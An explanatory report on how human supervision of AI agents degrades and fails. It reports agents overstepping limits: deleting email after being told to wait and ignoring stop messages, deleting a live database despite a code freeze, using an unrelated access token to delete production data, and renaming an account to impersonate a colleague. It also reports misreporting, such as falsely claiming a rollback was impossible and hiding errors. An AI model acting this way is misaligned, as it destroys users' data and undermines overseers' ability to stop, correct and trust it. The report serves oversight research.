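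They attribute the resulting loss of scrutiny to automation bias, approval fatigue and disengagement, but they base this on existing research and do not measure saturation in a working system. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with their account. People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

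Reid and colleagues also warn that saturation can set in long before any failure gets through. Suppose a reviewer needs a minute to check an action properly, and agents produce 65 actions an hour. If the reviewer takes the full minute, a queue grows by five actions an hour and reaches 40 by the end of an eight-hour day, when a manager would probably notice it. If the reviewer cuts each check to 55 seconds, the queue stays empty and nobody sees a problem. The queue would stay empty even at 240 actions an hour if the reviewer cut each check to 15 seconds.

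## Losing track of the agent's work and losing the skill to do it

A reviewer who gives each action 15 seconds may approve all the right ones and still have little idea of what the agent has built. This causes no trouble until the agent fails and the reviewer has to take over. Reviewers often perform poorly at that point, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Its two main causes develop at very different speeds.

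The supervisor may have lost situation awareness or the skill to do the work. Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. A supervisor can lose it within minutes or hours, while losing the skill usually takes months.

Suppose a coding agent spends three hours moving a company's payment records to a new database, then stops halfway with totals that don't match. A developer who has lost track of the work needs to find out which records the agent moved, and an hour with the log might be enough. But if the developer has forgotten how to reconcile two databases, they could read the log all day and still not know what to do. One way to tell these problems apart is to give the developer a full account of the agent's work and plenty of time. If they can then finish the job, the problem was that they had lost track of the work. In an emergency there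 is no time for this test, so the two problems look the same.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described both causes in an argument about industrial plants and aircraft. It begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge gives several reasons why people do this job badly:

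1. **Manual skill fades without use.** An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may control the process like a novice.
2. **Knowledge fades too.** People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.
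3. **The operator has no current picture of the process.** Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act before forming that picture.
4. **Taking over is harder than ordinary work.** Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual.
5. **Monitoring is no substitute for control.** If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

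Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. The first two steps of the argument concern skill and the third concerns awareness, so it covers both explanations of a poor takeover. The argument also implies that the loss of skill will be delayed, because early supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, which later supervisors won't have. Many senior developers who now supervise coding agents similarly rely on skills they gained by writing code themselves.

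The paper argues from scattered studies and doesn't estimate how quickly any of these losses occur. The first step also applies less well to software, because writing code doesn't depend on finely timed movements. Unlike a pilot, who has to keep flying, a developer can often leave a stopped agent's files until the next day.

Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine without the pilot realising. When the autopilot reached its limit, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Similarly, a coding agent can work around a broken tool for hours, leaving the supervisor unaware of the fault until the workarounds fail.

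### Awareness can fade within one session

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens when automation suddenly stops helping. Participants made route decisions in a simulated driving task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people. The experiment compared five levels of automation:

- the person decided without help;
- the system recommended a route and the person decided;
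- the system chose a route and acted if the person agreed;
- the system acted unless the person vetoed its choice;
- the system decided and acted alone.

An approval request from a coding agent resembles the third level. Watching an agent and interrupting when necessary resembles the fourth.

When the expert system failed, people who had worked with full automation made decisions more slowly and had lower situation awareness than those who had worked manually. Intermediate levels of automation reduced decision speed and situation awareness less. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) cites the experiment as evidence that passive monitoring harms people's understanding of a changing situation even when they still notice its basic facts. A developer who passively monitors an agent might know which file it edited last but not why.

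Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the delay and the lower awareness was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Skill loss is an unlikely explanation because the experiment was far too short. Some of the delay may have been the time people need to switch from monitoring to deciding, which Bainbridge also mentions, but this would not explain the lower awareness.

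Later work suggests that people may understand a situation reasonably well and still be slow to act when automation fails. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear moving targets from a screen at ten levels of automation. In some ten-minute trials, the computer handed control back three times, for a minute each. During normal operation, people did best when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, much like a user who approves a plan and lets an agent execute it. The paper reports that taking people out of the execution made their recovery worse when the automation failed, although awareness tended to be higher at the more automated levels.

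Supervisors are also poor judges of their own awareness. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. Asking developers whether they are still following the agent's work is therefore a weak check. It would be more informative to ask them what the agent will do next and compare their answer with what it does.

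### What went wrong on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

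A gradual loss of awareness explains little of the pilots' first response, although people often cite the crash as an out-of-the-loop failure. The pilots noticed almost at once that the autopilot had disconnected and that they had lost reliable speed readings. The readings failed suddenly, so closer attention to the instruments during the cruise would have given them little warning.

Lack of practice explains the first mistake better. The aircraft would have kept flying if the pilots had held pitch and engine thrust near their cruise settings. According to the BEA, they had not trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They therefore seem never to have had this skill, though routine use of the autopilot gave them few chances to acquire it.

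The cockpit's design helps explain why the crew did not recover. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computer treated the data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning returned. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem. The cockpit also had no direct display of the angle between the wings and the airflow, which determines whether an aircraft stalls. But design is not a complete explanation either, because the crew did not respond correctly during the 54 seconds when the warning worked.

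Most plausibly, the crew's lack of practice led to the stall, confusing warnings helped prolong it, and their failure to understand the situation was partly a result of both. Software can mislead a supervisor in the same way. If a test program crashes and reports no failures, the tests appear to have passed. When the supervisor repairs the program, errors appear, and the repair can seem to have caused them.

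### Does more automation make failures worse?

The National Academies use the term "lumberjack effect" for the claim that more automation improves performance when all is well but makes it worse when the automation fails. The name refers to the idea that taller trees fall further. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which covered 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and correlated the ranking with how well people performed. A correlation of 1 means people always did better with the more automated system, and −1 means they always did worse.

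| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The costs seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Software agents go further by also carrying out the actions they choose.

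The averages support the claim, but the evidence about failures is thin. It comes from nine experiments, two of which found no difference and two of which found slightly better recovery with more automation. The method shows only the direction of an effect, so we can't tell from a correlation of −0.34 whether recovery took one second longer or ten minutes longer. The result for situation awareness only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049) in a one-sided test.

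In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that these findings may not apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 studies included non-students, and those four showed little sign of the predicted pattern. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked with four levels of automated procedures in a full simulator of a plant's control room. More automation did not change routine performance or workload, but situation awareness improved.

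This seriously challenges the claim that automation always reduces awareness. Perhaps skilled operators used the time they saved to look at the rest of the plant. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after a failure, because the results reported for the nuclear operators don't include performance after the automation stopped. Only one of the four studies without student participants measured this. It tested air traffic controllers and found no difference. The lumberjack effect is therefore mostly untested among professionals, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't show that they are immune.

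Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether automation comes in levels. Several airlines defined a simple hierarchy for their pilots and later abandoned it, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways. A coding agent's permissions can be similarly mixed. For example, an agent might read files freely, ask before running commands and be unable to publish anything. Describing that agent as "medium automation" would not help much in predicting what its supervisor will know when it fails.

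The National Academies conclude that intermediate automation improves awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough to solve the out-of-the-loop problem. Keeping a person in the approval step may therefore help less than it appears to.

### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that professionals may lose skill after working with AI. It covered colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

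| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI was introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided examinations was statistically significant, and it remained after adjustment for several differences between patients. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

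However, something other than AI use may have changed, and the study was observational, with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, 74% more than before, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in a slightly smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, or to a change in workload or in the patients.

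Lack of practice also doesn't explain the decline well. The doctors still did 648 examinations without AI, only 18% fewer than in the earlier period. If AI caused the decline, the doctors may have started to search differently, for example by waiting for the highlighted box. A habit like this could form and disappear faster than a skill. The study can't show whether the doctors had formed a habit or lost skill, because it didn't follow them through a later period without AI.

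Most evidence about programmers comes from people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor most needs when an agent's code fails.

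The experiment is better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study because it was randomised. But it measured what people learned in a single session, and the assistant answered questions in a chat instead of working on its own as an agent does. Some participants who had AI also did well, especially those who asked it to explain ideas. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who did well may have been better learners anyway.

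Together the two studies suggest different risks for experienced developers and beginners. An experienced developer might get worse at finding errors unaided, though nobody has shown this clearly. A beginner who delegates the work from the start may never acquire the skill, and the evidence for that is stronger. Mitchell and colleagues add the case of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language, and who can therefore be a beginner at the work they supervise.

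### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who rely on agents have fewer occasions to seek evidence, question an answer or work through a problem. These people then adopt shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, which make them approve poor work more readily.

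They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train language models on human feedback and may judge deployed agents by how often users approve their work. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which would be even easier to approve without thinking. This could happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is a poor measure of correct work.

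The steps have unequal support:

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Using AI weakens skills or prevents people from gaining them | Some, from colonoscopy and from developers learning a library |
| Less skilled supervisors miss more errors | Some, since advanced programmers found more silent errors than beginners did |
| Worn-down supervisors approve more harmful actions | Suggestive, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts |
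| Approvals influence how developers train agents | Plausible, since human feedback is common in training, but the weight of routine approvals is unclear |
| Training then favours work that is easy to approve | Indirect, since users tend to prefer models that agree with them |
| This work weakens supervisors further | No direct test |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and its first half is less certain than their slogan suggests. Most of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, while supervising an agent may still exercise some of the skills the task requires. A developer practises debugging when tracing an agent's error through five files, but not when approving the change after reading its summary. The harm may therefore come more from shallow supervision than from supervision itself.

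A simple calculation shows why some weak approvals need not start the loop. Suppose an agent that skipped a step can write either a candid report that mentions this or a smooth one that leaves it out. Alert supervisors approve 90% of candid reports but only 40% of smooth ones, because they often discover the omission. Tired supervisors approve 80% of candid reports and 95% of smooth ones. If *t* is the share of supervisors who are tired, the approval rates are

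candid: 0.90 − 0.10*t*

smooth: 0.40 + 0.55*t*

The two rates are equal when *t* is about 0.77, so on these invented figures approvals reward omission over candour only when more than about three-quarters of supervisors are tired. The threshold would be lower if alert supervisors missed more omissions. A developer could check for this problem by comparing a sample of approved reports with the agent's log.

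Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they take as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting agents' faults. But this trend also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because approvals from tired reviewers can do less damage to training if human feedback counts for less in it.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt. Users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so today's difficulties with agents may be temporary. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users already interrupt the agent more often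 than new users do, although nobody knows whether they also catch more of its errors.

Their second reply is that people already report difficulty concentrating and thinking critically. They add that a study of essay writers found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model. These reports are consistent with a real problem, but they can't show whether it will last. The brain measurements are even weaker evidence, since reduced connectivity during an assisted task could mean the task was easier.

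The third reply is that agents are changing faster than people can adjust, and that some improvements make errors harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason better also made them invent more false information about the tools they used. Adapting depends on errors staying similar enough to learn from, so a supervisor who has spent six months learning where one model tends to go wrong may have to start again when its developer replaces it.

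## Failing to stop an agent and repair what it did

Even a supervisor who has followed an agent's work and still has the skill to do it may be unable to limit the damage when the agent goes wrong. Recovery can fail in five ways. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from its customer database, and the agent starts deleting records that aren't duplicates.

- *Noticing too late*: the supervisor discovers the deletions the next morning.
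- *Having no working stop control*: the supervisor closes the agent's window, but the script it launched keeps running.
- *Misunderstanding what happened*: the supervisor believes the agent's report that it changed only one table, and repairs that table while another stays damaged.
- *Being unable to reverse the effects*: the company has no usable backup.
- *Restoring the system but not the world outside it*: a backup brings the records back, but the customers have already received emails closing their accounts.

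Each failure needs its own remedy. If an agent has already deleted data and the company has no backup, a better stop button won't restore it. Even a company with backups can't use them to recall an email the agent has sent.

### How much time the supervisor has

To prevent permanent harm, a supervisor has to finish four steps before the harm becomes irreversible:

*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*

where *n* is the time taken to notice the problem, *u* to understand it, *d* to decide what to do and *a* to act. *T* is the time until the harm becomes irreversible, and both sides count from the moment it begins.

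Suppose an agent deletes five records a second and an alert appears as soon as the deletions start. The supervisor takes 20 seconds to see the alert, 30 to work out what the agent is doing, 10 to decide and 15 to reach the stop control and use it. By then 75 seconds have passed and the agent has deleted 375 records. If the alert came a minute late, the agent would delete another 300.

How bad this is depends on *T*. If each deletion is permanent, *T* is zero for every record, and a faster supervisor can only reduce the number lost. If the database keeps deleted records for 48 hours, the company can get all 375 back, provided the supervisor works out how to restore them in that time.

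Stopping first and investigating afterwards would cut 30 seconds from the response and save 150 records. This is sensible when a pause does little harm, but riskier when the agent is halfway through moving payment records between databases, because an abrupt halt can leave some records in both databases or in neither.

### The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and can manage their inbox, calendar and chat apps. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." In late February 2026, the agent began mass-deleting her email (Krebs on Security, 2026).

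Yue's posts and a screenshot of her messages, which Willison (2026) reproduced, show where recovery failed. She noticed the problem while the agent was still working and asked it at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one meant to loop until it had cleared all the old mail. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was installed. According to Tom's Hardware, she killed the processes there.

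Yue's messages probably failed because they reached the agent as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw already recognised certain phrases as stop commands, and the release notes for its next version show that the developers added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed (OpenClaw, 2026). The program still requires the phrase to be the whole message, presumably so that a passing mention of stopping doesn't halt the agent. Another of Yue's messages, "Stop don't do anything", might therefore still not work. A person in a hurry shouldn't have to guess the right words, which is a reason to provide a stop control that doesn't depend on the conversation.

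Her original safeguard also depended on the conversation. Yue said that the large inbox had triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its conversation history to make room for more, and that the agent had lost her instruction in the process. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a post in which she called this a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The workflow's earlier good performance thus contributed to the failure, as often happens with complacency.

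It is less clear how much email she lost permanently. The OECD entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* gives the number of deleted emails as "hundreds", but the entry's text is an AI-generated summary. The agent's commands referred to moving mail to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days. The case is therefore much better evidence that a stop control failed than that emails were permanently lost.

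### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

Replit is a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent could reach it because the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

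One of Lemkin's posts asked whether Replit had deleted the database since his last session, so he seems to have discovered the loss afterwards. He also had no effective way to prevent it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, but it existed only as an instruction to the agent, repeated eleven times in capital letters. On 20 July he wrote that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent had just broken another one.

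The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin reporting on 19 July that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, but SaaStr found that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on the subject.

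A false report like this can turn a recoverable loss into a permanent one. Replit's rollback discards every change made after the chosen point, so a user who believed the agent and spent a week re-entering records would have to choose between the old data and the new. A user who deleted the project because it seemed useless might lose both. Lemkin avoided these losses because he tried the rollback anyway.

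Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live use, an improved rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025). Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. These changes address the shared database and the wrong advice, but SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

Most public information about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's messages to him. The messages are good evidence of what the agent told him but not of why it deleted the data, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour without any reliable record of the cause.

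### A restored database and a lost Saturday

A case from April 2026 shows how consequences can outlast a successful repair. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent hit a credential problem while working on a test version of the software. To fix it, the agent took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

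Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In the meantime he restored a three-month-old backup. Customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS's newest clients were missing from the restored backup, but the payment system kept billing them.

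Railway later recovered the whole database, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported on the company's blog. This restored the records but not the time people had lost that Saturday. Abdelwahab also explained that people who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent had used a programming interface without this delay. Railway has since applied the delay to both. For this kind of deletion, *T* has risen from zero to two days, so people no longer need to respond within nine seconds, which nobody can do.

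Press reports describe other large losses in less detail. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that a developer lost 48,000 files to Claude Code within 103 seconds. At that rate, about 466 files a second, a supervisor who took 75 seconds to respond would have lost some 35,000 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the agent's mishandling of links that make one folder appear inside another. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent wiped a developer's profile folder while trying to undo an earlier mistake.

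Such cases prove that these failures can happen, but they can't show how often. Suppose agents run 100 million sessions and the press reports 100 disasters. The true rate is one in 500,000 sessions if half of all disasters become public, but one in 10,000 if only 1% do. News coverage probably also exaggerates how hard recovery usually is, because reporters rarely cover a deletion that a developer reversed in a minute.

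### What driving studies found about taking over

Most measurements of how quickly people take over from automation come from cars. Takeover time is usually the interval between a warning and the driver's first steering or braking response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

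The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give drivers, because slower drivers need longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers to resume control when nothing was wrong, and their times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26.

A person can also take over the controls well before regaining full control. Gold, Damböck and colleagues found in *"Take over!"* (2013) that drivers given 5 seconds' warning reacted sooner but handled the situation worse than drivers given 7. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers' steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they took over. How quickly an agent's supervisor first responds may likewise be a poor guide to how soon things are back to normal.

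The times measured in these experiments don't transfer well to software agents. The drivers sit at the controls, usually hear an alarm and respond with a movement they have practised for years. Yue's controls were in another room, and Lemkin had no alarm. A supervisor may also have to read a log to understand the problem, while a driver can often see it through the windscreen. But many agents, unlike a car on a motorway, can pause safely at any moment, so a designer can often give the supervisor more time to respond. In the 2018 Uber crash, by contrast, the alert came too late for anyone to act on it, so safety depended on the operator already watching the road.

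Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, measured how long 37 people took to intervene when an agent working across several applications needed correcting. The median was 65.7 seconds with a chat interface and 85.3 seconds with a more detailed one, although the difference was not statistically reliable. An agent deleting five records a second would delete about 330 and 430 records in those times. Just stopping an agent might take less time, because the participants had to change particular details of a task while leaving others alone.

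### What checkpoints can and cannot restore

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that the user can return to. It can fail in several ways. PocketOS kept its backups in the volume that the agent deleted, and its remaining copy lacked three months of bookings. A checkpoint that covers only the code also can't restore a lost database.

Returning an agent to a checkpoint can also create new errors. Suppose an agent pays a $400 invoice, then makes a mistake, and the supervisor restores the state from before the payment. The restored agent has no memory of paying and may pay again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that current checkpoint systems allow this. Ordinary software can label each request so that the recipient recognises a repeat, but an agent writes the request from scratch each time, so the new label may not match the original.

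Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56 runs, the error was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Errors typically occurred in the first fifth of a run but became visible much later, so a recent checkpoint would often have included the error.

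The main example is an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent was logged in to the company's chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have let it try again, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, yet no response removed the faulty state. This figure overstates how often repair fails, because the researchers studied only failed runs, and a run in which the agents repaired the error would often have succeeded. A language model also annotated the runs. The counts are therefore more useful for showing why a checkpoint may be insufficient than for estimating how often agents recover.

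### TaskVM: undo and independent checks

Undo works differently from a checkpoint. Instead of bringing back an old copy, the system carries out new actions that cancel the effects of earlier ones. Yang and colleagues divide an agent's actions by how far this is possible:

- *Reversible* actions leave nothing behind once undone, such as ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted.
- *Compensatable* actions have lasting effects that a further action can offset. An agent can follow a mistaken announcement with a correction, though people will already have read the announcement.
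- *Irreversible* actions, such as completing a financial settlement, have no remedy within the system.

TaskVM is a system for supervising agents that operate applications by clicking and typing. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a project briefing back by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must stay as it is. For each item, TaskVM displays the value the user wants, anything the agent must preserve and what the application currently shows. A separate model checks fresh screenshots before the system marks the task as complete. If the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM lists the steps it can restore and flags those it can't.

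A log of independently checked results would have helped Lemkin, who had to rely on the agent's account of the damage. But TaskVM's checker can examine only what appears on the screen, and it uses the same underlying model as the agent, so the two may make the same mistake.

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two simpler agents on 36 tasks. TaskVM met every applicable requirement in 21 tasks, an agent that worked directly from screenshots did so in 18, and one that planned first did so in 17. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as the direct agent. The difference was clearer in restoring an earlier state, which TaskVM managed in 4 of the 6 tasks that tested it. The other agents had no restore command and failed all 8 of theirs.

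The 37 people in the user study tried both TaskVM and a chat interface, while replayed recordings kept the agent's behaviour the same. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control over recovery (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| People who used rollback | 11 | 2 |
| Successful interventions by the end of the trial | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

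People felt more in control with TaskVM and trusted it more, but they were no more successful at correcting the agent. An interface that increases confidence without improving performance could make complacency worse.

The two interfaces had equal success rates, but nobody succeeded with both. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, eighteen only with the chat interface, and one with neither. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how individuals intervened, but in that case the more capable participants should have succeeded with both. Some feature of the tasks or their order may have determined who succeeded. The study is therefore weak evidence that the two interfaces are equally effective, and it doesn't show that TaskVM is better.

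### Asking the agent to repair its own error

A supervisor who doesn't know how to fix the damage may ask the agent to do it. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested how well this works. They collected 129 errors that agents had made by themselves in simulated tasks, such as changing the settings on the wrong phone line. They saved the simulation's state just after each error and had different models continue from there a total of 5,760 times.

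Each model received one of four levels of help: it was told nothing, told that an earlier action was wrong, told which action was wrong, or told which action was wrong and given a repair plan. The researchers counted a recovery as complete only if the agent corrected the error, left protected data intact and finished the task. In tasks with a simulated customer, the agent also had to follow the rules, tell the customer about the error and make no false claims.

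| Help given | Best model: error corrected | Best model: complete recovery | All 12 models: error corrected | All 12 models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Pointing out the error to the agent barely changed how often it recovered completely, and only a repair plan helped much. To write such a plan, a supervisor has to know what the agent changed and how to reverse it. Supervisors who have lost track of the work, or lost the skill to do it, are therefore the least able to write one, though they are the most likely to ask the agent for help.

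The rates are low partly because some of the errors were impossible to fix. The researchers proved this for 15 of the 129 errors and could not establish whether another 57 were fixable. On the remaining 57, which they showed to be fixable, the best model completed 54% of its recoveries when it had a plan. The average across all models includes several small ones, so it is a poor measure of how the strongest agents perform.

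Agents often completed a task without repairing their errors. In a set of tasks involving personal apps, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. A supervisor who checked only whether the agent had done what it was asked would have missed these errors. Most models also seldom disclosed them. Without a repair plan, the best model told the simulated customer about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%.

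In tasks made up of scripted requests, agents corrected their errors with the help of a plan in 84 runs, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. A supervisor should therefore check the repair again at the end of the task.

Dokme and colleagues also went through 30 runs step by step to find when an error became impossible to fix. They could identify the exact moment in nine runs, and each time it was the erroneous action itself. *T* was therefore zero in those runs, and the only protection would have been to prevent the action. In another 14 runs, the error was still fixable at the end, so a supervisor had the whole run to notice and respond.

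## Signs that supervision has weakened

A company needs to know whether its supervisors would catch an agent's error, even if its agents haven't yet caused a disaster. It can't observe complacency directly, so it has to infer it from records of what people approve, how long they take and what they open. Mitchell and colleagues propose several such indicators but don't test whether any predicts missed errors. Every indicator in the table can also have causes other than complacency.

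| Indicator | Worrying reading | Failure it may point to | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Climbs towards 100% | Complacency, approval fatigue | The agent has improved |
| Review time against task complexity | Stays flat as tasks get harder | Complacency, too much work | The reviewer knows this code well |
| Rate of disagreement | Falls over a session or over months | Vigilance failure, complacency | The user now gives clearer instructions |
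| Requests for evidence | Don't rise with the stakes | Complacency | The agent supplies the evidence unasked |
| Time from error to detection | Gets longer | Vigilance failure, lost awareness | A new audit has turned up old errors |
| Time to stop and restore | Gets longer | Recovery failure | The supervisor waited for a safe point to stop |

People supervising an agent can disagree with it without refusing a request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in about 46% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. A company that counted only refused requests would miss most of this. Frequent intervention doesn't prove understanding, though, because a person may intervene because they understand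 the code or only because the output looks wrong (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

Average detection time can appear to improve when supervisors become careless, because it includes only the errors they find. Suppose supervisors find five errors after one day and another five after 30 days, an average of 15.5 days. If they never find the second five, the average drops to one day.

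### Why a 97% approval rate is uninformative

Two supervisors can have the same approval rate even if one of them barely reads the requests. Suppose each receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and approves 970. The careful supervisor refuses 9 harmful requests and 21 harmless ones. The other refuses 30 requests more or less at random, and so stops an average of 0.3 harmful ones.

The refusal rate is more useful once the company knows how often the agent errs. If 50 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, a supervisor who refused 30 must have let at least 20 harmful ones through. If 10 were harmful, the 30 refusals could include anywhere from none to all of them.

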